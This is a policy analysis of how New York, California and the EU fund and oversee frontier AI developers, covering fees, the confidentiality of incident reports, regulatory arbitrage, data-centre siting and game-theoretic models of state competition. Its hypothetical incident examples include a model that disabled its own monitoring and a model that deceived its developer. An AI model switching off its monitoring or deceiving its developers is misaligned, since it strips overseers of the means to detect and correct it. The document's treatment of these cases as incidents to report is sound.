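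Overall, setting shares by revenue looks better, perhaps with a minimum payment to reflect the routine work. A legislature worried about departures could use tax money to cover a departed company's share for a year or two, so the remaining companies' bills rise gradually.

### Whether the office has a reason to be lenient

A regulator that depends on payments from the companies it supervises may hesitate to upset them. The strength of this incentive depends on the type of fee. If New York charged a fixed $2 million per company, the office would lose a fifth of its income when one of five companies left. Under a cost-sharing rule, the departure instead raises the other companies' bills, and the department can still recover the full cost as long as at least one company remains.

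This means the pressure on the office comes from the developers that stay, which have a reason to complain about its spending and are few enough to complain together. An office funded entirely from taxes would not face this pressure. But the state could still lose tax revenue and jobs if a developer closed its New York offices, and the governor and legislature would care about that however the office was funded.

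Elected officials also control the office's budget under either system, because even an office that can bill companies for its costs needs permission to spend the money. The legislature cut the governor's request for DIGIT by about half before any developer had paid an assessment.

The assessment gives New York little reason to compete for registrations. The department may collect only what it spends on administering the act, so an extra registrant lowers everyone else's bill without producing a surplus. Delaware, by contrast, earns far more from company charters than it spends on its registry.

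The department's record with cryptocurrency companies is a limited test of whether fees make a regulator lenient. The department had no power to charge these companies for supervision during its first seven years of licensing them, according to Treliant's *New York State Department of Financial Services 23 NYCRR Part 102*. The legislature changed the law in 2022, and the billing rule took effect on 19 April 2023, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*. If fees made the department lenient, its enforcement should have weakened after that.

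The department's reports do not suggest that it did. Asrow told legislators that in her four years in charge of cryptocurrency supervision, from 2022, the department tripled its team and collected more than $200 million through enforcement. Markets Media's *NY aims to collect supervisory costs from virtual currency firms* reported that Adrienne Harris, her predecessor as superintendent, had said the power to charge would allow the department to keep building that team.

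This is weak evidence, however. The figures come from an official presenting her department's work at a budget hearing, and they do not separate the years before and after billing began. Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, agreed to pay the department a $50 million penalty in January 2023, three months before the rule took effect. Several cryptocurrency companies had also collapsed in 2022, which would have given any regulator a reason to hire staff and open cases. At most, this record shows that a regulator can charge companies and still penalise them heavily.

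Drug companies have paid for part of the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, under a law that Congress must renew every five years. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates performance goals with the industry, including deadlines for deciding on applications. It used the fees to hire more reviewers, and its decisions became much faster. Researchers disagree about whether the deadlines made its reviews less careful.

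The companies' influence came from the regular negotiations over renewal. It did not depend on a threat to leave, because a drug company cannot avoid the agency without giving up American patients. New York's assessment has no expiry date in section 1428 and no performance goals attached, so developers have no similar occasion to bargain. A legislature would create one if it made such a fee temporary.

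### When a developer might leave because of the fee

A developer that leaves New York avoids the assessment but loses the profit on its sales there. Suppose, for illustration, that 4 percent of its worldwide revenue comes from New York customers and that it keeps a quarter of that revenue after the cost of serving them. The lost profit is then 1 percent of worldwide revenue (0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01), and leaving saves money only if the assessment is higher than that.

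For the example developer, 1 percent of revenue is $200 million, which is 100 times its $2 million assessment. With five equal shares, the office would have to cost $1 billion a year for the fee alone to justify leaving, far more than any plausible budget for an office that reads reports.

The company at the $500 million threshold earns only $5 million in profit from New York. If the department divided the office's cost equally among five developers, the fee would exceed that profit once the office cost more than $25 million a year, which is not far above the $21.2 million the governor requested. Had the legislature approved the full request, each developer would have owed $4.24 million, or about 85 percent of the smallest company's New York profit. With the adopted $10.4 million, each would owe about $2.1 million. If the department divided the cost by revenue instead, the fee would not exceed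 the smallest company's New York profit until the office cost more than $1 billion a year, the same as for the example developer.

Besides the assessment, a developer must pay staff and lawyers to prepare the filings the act requires, and leaving would save some of that money too. For a small company facing equal shares, the fee and these costs together could tip a decision that was already close. For a company the size of the example developer, the fee would have to reach tens of millions of dollars a year to deserve much attention, and hundreds of millions to decide the matter alone.

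These figures assume that a developer can avoid a state's fee only by giving up its customers there. If the three states accepted one another's filings and charged a developer only where it filed, the example developer could save $2 million by filing in California and still keep its New York customers. Even a much smaller saving would then be reason enough to file in another state. States that accept one another's filings should therefore either keep charging every developer that sells to their residents, wherever it files, or agree on a common fee.

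## Comparing confidentiality

New York's fee hardly matters to the example developer, but a leaked filing could cost it far more than $2 million. When choosing a jurisdiction, a large company may therefore care more about how an authority handles secrets than about its fees.

The most revealing filing is the quarterly summary of risks from internal use. To explain why a model is or isn't dangerous, the developer may have to describe what an unreleased system can do and which jobs it does inside the company. A competitor would learn a lot from that. An incident report is much shorter and need not contain trade secrets, but it can help an attacker. If the example developer reports that its successor model disabled its own monitoring, an attacker who sees the report learns which defence has failed, possibly before anyone has repaired it.

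Governments do lose sensitive records. In 2015 the US government's personnel office disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. If four authorities held the same report and each had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 3.9 percent.

Developers also worry about lawsuits. An incident report must explain why the event qualifies, so the company may have to state in writing that its model deceived it or contributed to a death, which would be useful to anyone suing it. A developer may trust the office it files with but not the other agencies that might receive a copy, such as a competition authority or a foreign government with its own AI companies. Finally, bad publicity can drive away customers even if no secret gets out. A legislature has less reason to protect developers from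 bad publicity than from theft, because publicity helps the public hold companies to account.

### New York's rules on secrecy

New York's Freedom of Information Law lets anyone ask a state agency for its records. The RAISE Act, in the text of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, exempts incident reports and reports of internal-use assessments from that law. The exemption covers whole documents, so the office does not have to decide whether each paragraph contains a trade secret.

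The exemption is flawed because it refers to internal-use reports made under section 1421, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. The drafters probably adapted California's text, where the corresponding reference is correct. A court would probably protect the summaries anyway, because section 1421 governs the framework under which developers make these assessments, and section 1422 requires a confidential channel for sending the summaries. A developer's lawyer would still want the legislature to correct the reference.

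The exemption also may not cover documents that the office later requires by rule, such as follow-up information after an incident. To keep those confidential, the developer might have to rely on the general trade secret exemption and show that disclosure would seriously harm its competitive position.

Within the office, only authorised staff may see reports about internal use. But the office may, at its discretion, pass incident reports and summaries to "other governmental entities", taking into account factors such as the severity of an incident and the need to coordinate. It must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can sue the developer under the same act. The act does not define "governmental entities" or limit the term to New York, so on its face the term could include agencies in Sacramento, Washington or Brussels. The act gives the developer no right to advance notice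 of a transfer.

A transferred report remains exempt from New York's public-records law, but New York cannot bind a recipient elsewhere. If the office sent a report to a Texas agency, Texas law would determine whether a newspaper could obtain it. The office would be wise to get a written promise of confidentiality first.

None of these protections keeps a report out of court. The exemption limits what the agency must give the public, but a party to a lawsuit can request the developer's copy. The RAISE Act does not let private individuals sue over violations, but someone injured by a model could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, and no clause stops a judge from admitting the incident report as evidence.

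Congress chose a different rule for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A 2022 federal law requires companies to report these attacks, but keeps the reports out of evidence and restricts regulators' use of them in enforcement. The law does not protect the underlying facts, so a victim can still seek the company's logs. New York could adopt the same rule, and injured people could still seek evidence of what happened.

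From 2028 the office must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. Anonymisation will give developers little protection because there are only a handful of large ones. If the report described a single case of deception in autumn 2027 and only one company had launched a major model that season, most readers in the industry would guess which company it was.

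### The public register and the owners' names

The information developers submit when they register is less protected than what they submit in incident reports. Section 1428, as published by the New York State Senate, keeps developers' contact details off the public list of registrants but does not expressly exclude the names of the developers' owners.

The exemption for incident reports does not cover disclosure statements either. A journalist could therefore request the ownership information, and the department would need a general ground to refuse, such as personal privacy. The names of a private developer's 5 percent holders may become public as a result.

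This could matter to a foreign state's investment fund, or to a cloud company with stakes in several rival laboratories. A new investor could stay off the statement by buying only 4.9 percent. Splitting a larger stake among shell companies should not work, because the duty covers beneficial owners, the people or entities who actually benefit from the shares. An existing investor could not get off the statement quickly by selling, because it covers the previous five years.

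A developer that went public would qualify for the 50 percent threshold and report less about its owners on New York's form, but its large shareholders would gain little secrecy. US securities law already requires most investors with more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares to disclose their stakes.

### California and the European Union

California and New York both exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public-records laws. California also exempts reports from employees under its whistleblower rules. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general may send incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security when they do so, whereas New York's office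 may consider those risks but does not have to.

The clause does not mention the internal-use summaries, which only staff with a specific need to know may see. It also does not mention foreign governments or other states, unless "state agencies" is read, less naturally, to include agencies outside California. So although New York may send California an incident report, California has no clear power to send one to New York.

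California's first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*), a year before New York's.

In the EU, protection depends on what a document contains. Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code, along with security interests and the conduct of investigations. Recital 167 gives the purpose as "trustful and constructive cooperation" among the authorities. Officials may request only data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it.

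Margoni and King (2026) point out that the protection in Article 78 is subject to the exceptions in EU trade-secrets law, which permit some disclosures in the public interest. They describe the Act as generally sending sensitive information to narrow audiences under confidentiality and releasing what public accountability requires. A citizen can also request documents from the Commission, which may refuse to protect commercial interests unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. A developer can therefore be less sure in the EU than in New York that a particular page will stay secret.

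Secrecy can also hinder the Commission. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) identifies trade-secrecy claims as a challenge for enforcing the Act. If a company labels everything confidential, officials have to spend time separating real secrets from ordinary information.

Article 78 lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if those regulators have signed an agreement guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. Without one, the Commission could not use Article 78 to give New York's office the example developer's incident report.

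| | New York | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public access to incident reports | Exempt | Exempt | Depends on the contents |
| Public access to internal-use summaries | Probably exempt, despite the faulty cross-reference | Exempt | No equivalent quarterly filing |
| Who else may receive incident reports | Other "governmental entities" | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | EU and national authorities; foreign regulators with a confidentiality agreement |
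| Trade secrets during a transfer | Office may consider them | Officials must strongly consider them | Officials must protect them |
| What the authority publishes | Registered developers; annual incident report from 2028 | Annual incident report from 2027 | List of models with systemic risk |

### Hiding a filing from the public or from other regulators

Suppose the example developer tells New York that its successor model kept its monitoring switched off for nine days in autumn 2027. It tells California that the same model had a monitoring fault, which staff fixed within an hour. If the two offices can talk to each other, they can discover the contradiction in a phone call, even though the public never sees either report.

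If the law forbids regulators to talk to each other, they can't discover that a developer has given them conflicting reports, because each office has only its own plausible version. Outsiders can't help, because they have neither version. New York also can't find out that California received a report that New York should have received too. Keeping reports from the public prevents journalists and researchers from scrutinising them, but officials can still compare filings unless the law also keeps the reports secret from other regulators.

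Some discrepancies would be innocent, because the laws define incidents differently and set different deadlines. An official who found a discrepancy would still have to ask the developer about it before drawing conclusions.

A developer that gives every authority the same honest account has little to fear if authorities compare their files. An authority that promised never to share its files would therefore appeal most to developers that tell different authorities different things. Developers can also have good reasons for wanting such a promise, such as fear of a foreign government's intelligence service or of a poorly secured computer system. Lawmakers can address those concerns by limiting exchanges to authorities that already receive the same kind of filing and protect it equally well. California, New York and Illinois all receive a large developer's quarterly summaries, so letting them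 compare the summaries would give few new people access to the information.

One state's promise of strict secrecy currently gives the example developer little protection. The developer must file in every state that requires it, so its secrets are only as safe as they are with the least careful authority that receives them. The promise would matter more if states accepted filings made elsewhere, because the developer could then file only with the most secretive office. The other authorities would learn nothing unless that office was allowed to share.

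### Confidential reporting in aviation

The best argument for promising secrecy is that people report more when they feel safe. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

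The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes names before it shares anything. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement, except for accidents or crimes, and it waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days.

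The system received about 400 reports a month in its early years and more than 7,000 a month by the late 2010s. That growth cannot all be due to confidentiality, because air traffic increased, filing moved online and airlines began forwarding reports from their own programmes.

Until 2001, an air traffic controller in Denmark who reported a mistake risked punishment, and journalists could obtain the report. Parliament then made reporting compulsory and confidential, and made it an offence to disclose a report. It also gave immunity to anyone who reported within 72 hours, except in cases such as accidents and sabotage. Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before.

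The 65-fold increase is hard to dismiss, though many of the new reports probably concerned small errors that controllers had not bothered to report before. The bigger problem is that Denmark changed its rules on secrecy, immunity and the duty to report at the same time, with no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many of the 980 reports secrecy alone would have produced.

That uncertainty matters for New York, which offers developers secrecy but no immunity. Its office must consider passing an incident report to the official who could sue over it, an arrangement similar to the one American pilots distrusted in 1975. Companies may also respond differently from pilots, who fear losing their careers. A company with a legal department can weigh a possible penalty against the chance that anyone will discover a missing report.

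Aviation reporting also keeps different information confidential than the AI laws do. NASA publishes the substance of many reports in a searchable database but conceals who sent them. Its analysts combine reports about the same event into one record before removing the names, so confidentiality does not prevent cross-checking. An AI authority could combine reports this way more easily than it could publish them anonymously, because removing the company's name would rarely disguise which of five developers sent a report.

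### What bank depositors did when secrecy ended

Foreign bank accounts provide evidence of what happens when some places keep secrets from other governments and others do not. In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, threatened sanctions against tax havens that refused to sign at least 12 treaties on exchanging bank information. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year. The treaties changed only secrecy towards other regulators, because they allowed tax offices abroad to ask about an account but did not make it public.

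Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, studied the effect using confidential data from the Bank for International Settlements. For 13 havens, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, they could see how much residents of each foreign country held there in each quarter from late 2003 to mid-2011. Their main sample contained 1,285 pairs of a home country and a haven, such as France and Switzerland. In simplified form, they estimated

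log(deposits) = β × treaty + pair effect + quarter effect

where "treaty" is 1 if the two countries have an agreement and 0 if not. The pair effect removes lasting differences, such as a shared language, and the quarter effect removes shocks common to all pairs, such as the financial crisis. The estimate of β was −0.1156, which means that a treaty reduced deposits by about 11 percent (e^−0.1156 = 0.891).

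Companies that were not evading tax owned some of this money. If tax evaders held half of the deposits, as the economists assumed, the evaders' deposits fell by roughly 22 percent.

Depositors do not seem to have moved most of the money back to their home countries. Total deposits in the havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion between 2007 and 2011. Each additional treaty a country signed with other havens was associated with a 1.2 percent increase in deposits from that country in a haven that had no treaty with it, and with no increase in havens that did. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the international standard and its deposits fell by 15 percent, while Cyprus signed two and its deposits rose by 60 percent.

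The evidence that deposits fell is stronger than the evidence that they moved between havens. Treaties had no effect on deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, so a general decline in the cooperative havens is unlikely to explain the fall. When Johannesen and Zucman controlled for everything that changed from year to year in each home country and each haven, they still found a modest effect of treaties but could no longer detect the shifting. Some of the growth in places such as Hong Kong may have had other causes.

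The treaties were also weak. A tax office could ask only about a particular taxpayer whom it had well-documented grounds to suspect. Between 2006 and 2010, the United States made 894 requests under its more than 80 tax treaties, although one Swiss bank had admitted to having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Even so, some depositors moved their money. Johannesen and Zucman recommended one agreement covering all havens, because a partial network lets depositors move money to the havens it leaves out.

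Almost a third of the treaties that tax havens signed in 2009 were with other havens, and probably served only to reach the required 12. AI regulators could sign agreements that achieve as little if their cooperation were judged by the number they signed.

A bank depositor could move money to Singapore and go on living in Paris, but an AI developer that avoids New York's law has to give up its New York customers. The depositors were also mostly evading tax, which is non-compliance rather than arbitrage. The size of the effect is therefore no guide to how many developers would move. The effect does suggest that if a developer could choose where to file and keep its customers, an office that refused to share information would draw filings away from offices that shared it.

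### Data centres under foreign law

Some governments have gone further and offered to let another country's law apply to computers in their territory. A data embassy is a data centre in one country under the legal control of an outside party, usually a foreign state. The first came from a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. Estonia uses it to back up essential government records.

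Saudi Arabia has proposed a much broader version in its draft Global AI Hub Law, which its communications regulator published on 14 April 2025. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes three types of hub. A foreign state would run a "private hub" by itself, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). In an "extended hub", a company would operate under an agreement with such a state. In a "virtual hub", a Saudi provider would store customers' data under the law of an approved foreign country.

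The proposal is not yet law. The consultation closed on 14 May 2025, and in its blog post *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation*, the data-centre contractor Introl expected the final text in early 2026. The draft was still under review in June 2026, according to *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), a post on the blog Across Africa News.

DGA Group describes the draft's aim as attracting foreign governments and companies to build AI infrastructure in the kingdom. Analysts and industry insiders cited by Computer Weekly thought the law would also help the kingdom obtain advanced chips that the United States restricted. Avoiding AI reporting rules does not appear to be the draft's main purpose.

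If the example developer trained its next model in a Saudi hub, it would still have to file in New York and Brussels once it sold the model there. But the hub could make the filings harder to check. If New York's office doubted the developer's compute figures and asked for the chip logs, the developer might reply that the law governing the hub forbids it to hand them over. American courts can order a company to produce documents despite a foreign secrecy law, but they weigh the foreign country's interests first, and the dispute could last months.

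A private hub could also help regulators. If a country with strict reporting duties extended its law to the hub, its inspectors might gain access to a building they could not otherwise enter. The outcome would depend on the agreement between the two governments and on whose law the hub adopted. In the meantime, New York and the EU could require any developer that sells to their residents to keep its training records where their officials can obtain them.

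## Estimating whether a developer would move and whether governments would follow

A developer has a financial reason to leave a jurisdiction if escaping the filing duties would save it more than leaving would cost. With every amount counted per year, the condition is

fees + work + delay + exposure > relocation + lost profit + harm to reputation

The left side is what the developer saves. Fees are charges it would no longer pay, such as New York's assessment. Work is the cost of the staff and lawyers who prepare the filings. A developer saves little of this cost by leaving one state if it must write almost the same quarterly summary for another. Delay is the profit it loses while a launch waits for a filing or an official's reply. Exposure is the expected cost of the leaks, lawsuits and penalties that filing makes possible, so a 1 percent yearly chance of losing $200 million counts as $2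 million.

The right side is what the developer gives up. Relocation includes the one-off cost of moving, spread over the years the developer expects to benefit, and any rise in its running costs. Lost profit is the profit (not the revenue) on sales it can no longer make. Harm to reputation is what it loses when customers, employees or investors elsewhere dislike the move.

Suppose the example developer would save $5 million a year by escaping one law: $2 million in fees, $1 million in work and $2 million in exposure. These figures, like all the others for the example developer, are assumed. Delay is zero because none of the three state laws makes a developer wait for approval before a launch. If one did, delay could easily outweigh everything else on the left side. If the successor model earned $3 million a day in profit, a two-week wait would cost $42 million.

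### If the duty follows the place of training

Suppose Texas, where the example developer trains its models, passed a law that applied only to models trained there and cost the developer $5 million a year. The developer's best alternative site is in Oklahoma.

The successor's training run uses 100,000 chips for 52 days, or about 125 million chip-hours. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, the run costs $500 million. If the run would cost 2 percent more in Oklahoma, moving it there would mean spending an extra $10 million to save $5 million, so the developer should stay in Texas.

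Small changes could reverse that decision. The developer breaks even if Oklahoma is only 1 percent more expensive. If electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of the run, a 10 percent fall in Oklahoma's electricity price would bring the developer to about that point, and a larger fall would make the move worthwhile. A rise in the yearly chance of a leak from 1 percent to 4 percent would also make it worthwhile, because the saving would then be $11 million.

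This assumes that the developer can rent equivalent computing in either state. If it had to spend $20 million moving equipment and staff, and expected to train in Oklahoma for five years, relocation would cost another $4 million a year before interest.

A duty tied to training is therefore most likely to drive away developers that were already nearly indifferent between two sites. A legislature can't easily know how many such developers there are, because the number depends on electricity prices and rents that it doesn't control.

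### If the duty follows sales

Now suppose the $5 million comes from New York's law, and that the developer can escape it only by giving up its New York customers. New York provides 8 percent of its revenue, at a profit margin of 30 percent:

$20 billion × 0.08 × 0.30 = $480 million

The developer would lose $480 million a year to save $5 million. With half that share of revenue and a 25 percent margin, as in the fee calculation, it would still lose $200 million. Errors in the estimates hardly matter here, whereas in the Texas example a difference of one percentage point in training costs determined the outcome.

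The developer might recover some of the profit, for instance if a New York bank bought the service through its New Jersey office. But it would have to recover about 99 percent to come out ahead. It could also lose sales outside New York, because a company with offices in several states may prefer a supplier that can serve all of them.

A developer saves roughly the same amount by leaving a market of any size, but it loses more profit by leaving a larger one. At a 30 percent margin, the example developer would give up a market to save $5 million only if its sales there were below about $17 million, or 0.08 percent of its revenue. Vermont has about 0.2 percent of the US population. If Americans provided half of the developer's revenue, it would make about $6 million a year in profit from Vermont. That is slightly more than the $5 million saving, so even Vermont could impose such a duty without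 losing the developer.

Small developers are more likely to leave small states. A company with $500 million in revenue and the same spread of customers would earn $12 million a year in New York but only about $150,000 in Vermont. If Vermont's law cost it close to $5 million, it would stop selling there.

### What decides where companies build data centres

In the Texas example, both sites were ready to use. In practice, a developer may have no second site, because a training run needs more electricity than most places can supply at short notice.

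The best evidence on location comes from a study of 4,283 US data centres in the journal *Nature Cities*, summarised in NYU Tandon's *Inside the Urban Machine*. The strongest predictor of where data centres stood was how much electricity local power plants could generate. Skilled IT workers and fast internet connections also mattered, and developers were drawn to areas with closed coal plants, which often still have heavy-duty power lines. The study covers data centres of every kind, and it identifies broad patterns but does not explain individual companies' decisions (Nordqvist 2026, *The AI boom is inheriting the geography of America's old energy economy*).

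AI training may be easier to move than other computing. According to ASHRAE, a society of heating and cooling engineers, data centres traditionally had to be near population centres and network hubs, but AI work is shifting priorities towards power and land. Training, unlike running a chatbot, does not require quick responses to users, so a developer can train models in one place and sell them in another. A duty tied only to training would therefore be easier to avoid than older data-centre patterns suggest.

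Industry surveys agree that power is a major concern. Foley & Lardner's *2026 Data Center Development Report* (2026) surveyed more than 100 US experts and executives, and developers, providers and operators all named energy as the greatest obstacle between now and 2030. For developers, the main current obstacle was permits, which 53 percent cited. Area Development (2026), a magazine about choosing business sites, found that 82.6 percent of respondents rated power availability "very important", though its survey covered other industries too. In a Bloom Energy survey reported by Techstrong IT, 84 percent of data-centre operators ranked power first. Bloom has an interest in that result because it sells on-site power equipment, but the other surveys also found that power was important.

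Waits of two to four years for a grid connection are common in the main US markets, according to Area Development. New transmission lines can take three to five times as long to build as a large data centre, according to *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, a Tom's Hardware article on the International Energy Agency's 2026 outlook.

A developer loses money quickly if its chips arrive before its power supply. Ian Nieboer, an analyst at the energy research firm Enverus, estimates that a year's wait then costs $8.4 million to $14.7 million per megawatt of computing capacity, compared with under $1 million before construction (Nieboer 2026, in *Election Aftershocks*). If the example developer's 100,000 chips needed 150 megawatts, each idle day would cost $3.5 million to $6 million. One day's delay at a new site would therefore cost about as much as the lighter law saves in a year.

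The same estimates suggest that a filing duty could affect a developer's choice of site before construction, when it can still drop a site cheaply. Nieboer expects developers to keep more backup sites and do more "shopping between jurisdictions" as local opposition grows. Limits on data centres won 44 of 45 local votes around the November 2026 elections. A developer with five candidate sites might use a filing duty to decide between two that were otherwise equal, but it would have little reason to reconsider once it had ordered the chips.

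Texas is attracting many of the new data centre projects. *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) reports that Virginia gained about 30 data centres a year from 2023 to 2025, while announced projects would give Texas 155 a year from 2028 to 2030. Many of these projects will probably never open. If every announced US project went ahead, data centres would use about 2,086 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than three times one consultancy's forecast of 606.

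Texas had other attractions before California and New York had AI laws, so its growth doesn't show that developers are moving to avoid those laws. CBRE (2026), a property company, lists the Dallas area's land, competitive power costs, deregulated electricity market and fibre network. Klement's *Data centres boost the energy transition* describes a Swiss study that found construction from 2022 to 2025 concentrated in regions with the lowest energy costs, including Texas and Virginia. California's law can't explain that pattern because it took effect only in 2026.

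A duty tied to where a developer's research staff work would be harder to avoid than one tied to its servers. Within the United States, a company can install its chips wherever it has electric power, but sending the most advanced ones abroad may require an export licence. Researchers are harder to move than chips, though they don't need to live near the data centre. The example developer's engineers already work in San Francisco while it trains its models in Texas. Over several years, a company could still open a laboratory elsewhere.

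States compete for data centres, mainly with tax breaks. Most of the ten markets that investors rated most attractive in CBRE's survey offer state tax incentives. If a state exempted the example developer's $3 billion chip purchase from a 6 percent sales tax, the developer would save $180 million, as much as it would save in 36 years by escaping the filing duty. A government that wants a data centre can therefore offer much stronger inducements than lighter filing requirements.

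### Two governments choosing strict or light rules

Governments might still weaken their rules if they believed that developers would respond. Suppose that two states, A and B, each choose between a strict law with filing duties and a light one without them. Assume that hosting developers' training sites is worth 10 points to the two states together, in jobs and taxes. Assume also that receiving the filings is worth 3 points to a strict state, after subtracting the work of reading them, because its officials can act on what they learn.

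If the states have the same rules, they share the sites equally and get 5 points each. If duties apply where developers train their models and the rules differ, we assume for now that every developer moves to the state with lighter rules, leaving the strict state with neither sites nor filings. If duties apply where developers sell, they have nothing to gain by moving their sites, and a strict state receives filings from every developer that sells there.

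| Rules | Duties follow training | Duties follow sales |
|---|---|---|
| Both strict | A: 8, B: 8 | A: 8, B: 8 |
| A strict, B light | A: 0, B: 10 | A: 8, B: 5 |
| A light, B strict | A: 10, B: 0 | A: 5, B: 8 |
| Both light | A: 5, B: 5 | A: 5, B: 5 |

When duties depend on where a model is trained, states A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better with light rules whatever the other does. If B is strict, A gets 10 points by being light and 8 by being strict. If B is light, A gets 5 points by being light and nothing by being strict. Both states therefore choose light rules and get 5 points each, although each would get 8 if both were strict.

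When a developer's duties depend on where it sells, a state gets 8 points for strict rules and 5 for light ones, whatever its neighbour does. Light rules no longer attract developers, so a state that adopts them only gives up the filings.

The training column depends heavily on the assumption that every developer moves. Suppose instead that a fraction *r* of the strict state's sites would move. A state with a strict neighbour gains 5*r* points of sites by switching to light rules and loses 3 points of filings, so it switches only if *r* is above 0.6. A state with a light neighbour gets 8(1 − *r*) points by staying strict and 5 by having light rules, so it stays strict if *r* is below 0.375.

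If fewer than 37.5 percent of sites would move, both states therefore choose strict rules, even though duties depend on where training takes place. If more than 60 percent would move, both choose light rules. Between those two figures, each state does best by matching the other, so both could settle on strict rules or both on light ones. An agreement would be most useful in this range, because neither state would gain by breaking it.

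The evidence on electricity suggests that a filing duty alone would move far fewer than 37.5 percent of existing sites. But a government that wrongly believed the figure was 70 percent would still choose light rules. Developers and their lobbyists have good reason to encourage that belief, and no state can easily test it without passing a law.

Tying duties to sales still leaves states some reason to keep their rules light. If A's officials discover a dangerous fault and the developer fixes it, B's residents benefit too. Suppose B gains 2 points this way without its own law. It would then have 7 points under light rules and 8 under strict ones, so it would still choose strict rules. If the expense of running an office lowered B's strict score by more than 1 further point, B would prefer to rely on A. Small states may reasonably make that choice, and it does little harm as long as one large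 state keeps collecting the filings.

The sales column also leaves out laboratories that only use their models internally. To cover those laboratories, the states would have to tie the duty to training or staff.

### A game played in turns

In the payoff table, both governments choose once, at the same time. Lancieri, with Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold, describes a game in which governments and companies respond to each other in turn. In the game's simpler, local version, each government treats other countries' rules as fixed.

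A government that decides to regulate normally starts with conduct inside its own borders, where its police, agencies and courts can enforce the law most easily. Companies then comply, withdraw from the market or evade the law. If they evade it, the government can tolerate the evasion or extend the law to conduct abroad.

Lancieri and his co-authors use "evasion" to mean moving an activity to a place with lighter rules while still hoping to serve customers in the original country. When the move is lawful, this is regulatory arbitrage. In one of their examples, Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence in copyright law, and still offered the service in Europe. European law did not reach the scanning because copyright law is territorial.

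Their example of a government responding is the US CLOUD Act of 2018. A federal appeals court had ruled that Microsoft did not have to give emails stored in European data centres to the FBI. Congress then required companies based in the United States to hand over data sought under a warrant or subpoena, wherever they stored it.

The local game can end in four ways: the government doesn't regulate, companies comply, some comply while others evade, or companies leave. Lancieri and his co-authors think evasion is fairly rare, partly because companies expect governments to respond. That expectation could also keep the developer in the Texas example from moving. Suppose it could move its training to a state with the same running costs for a one-off $20 million and save $5 million a year. It would recover the $20 million in four years. If it expected Texas to extend the law to sales after two years,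 it would expect to lose $10 million by moving, so it would stay.

This gives a legislature a reason to include a clause that applies to sales from the beginning, even if it expects no developer to move at first. New York's act and the EU AI Act both have such a clause, and Lancieri and his co-authors interpret the EU's as an attempt to prevent arbitrage and to lead the international debate.

A law that applies to developers based on where they sell can still contain duties that depend on where they train. The EU AI Act, for example, requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. It is unclear whether EU copyright law covers training outside the EU, so a developer that keeps its European customers may still have a reason to train elsewhere. A legislature should therefore check whether each duty depends on where training happens.

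In the global version of the game, companies can also influence the rules in other countries. A company that profits from moving can share the gains with its new host through jobs and exports, which encourages the host to keep its rules light. In an example from Lancieri and his co-authors, Ireland offered technology companies low taxes and light regulation, and Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched its incentives.

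This version has four possible outcomes. The outcome depends mostly on how far governments disagree and how much companies lose by making different products for different places.

| Outcome | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Governments tolerate some arbitrage, and companies can adapt cheaply | Consumer protection |
| International harmonisation | Governments bridge their differences because separate rules cost too much | Competition law on mergers |
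| One government's rules spread (the "Brussels effect") | Companies adopt a strict government's standard everywhere to keep a single product | Apple's use of USB-C chargers after an EU law |
| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Laws on online content |

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold expected AI regulation to fragment, with some selective cooperation, and thought a Brussels effect unlikely in the short to medium term. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, contrasts the Brussels effect with a more cooperative possibility, in which the EU AI Act is one approach among several and interacts with the others in an open-ended way.

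The prediction of fragmentation seems less convincing for filing duties than for AI regulation as a whole. Banning a feature or restricting training data may force a company to build a separate model, which is very expensive, while requiring a report within 72 hours instead of 15 days only makes the company report sooner. The example developer can sell the same model everywhere and send each authority a different form, so multiple local regimes could last a long time without much harm to anyone. The three states' shared definitions are already a modest kind of harmonisation.

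A limited Brussels effect is also possible. If the developer must finish New York's incident report within three days, it may find it simplest to send California's the same day. But it has no commercial reason to send a report to a state that doesn't require one, because a confidential report helps only the authority that receives it, unlike a common charger, which helps customers everywhere.

### What the models leave out

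A developer that dislikes a law has cheaper options than moving, such as lobbying. Suppose $2 million of lobbying gave the example developer an even chance of getting a law repealed that costs it $5 million a year. The expected saving in the first year would be $2.5 million. Governments could therefore weaken their rules without any developer moving, and a study that counted only relocations would miss this.

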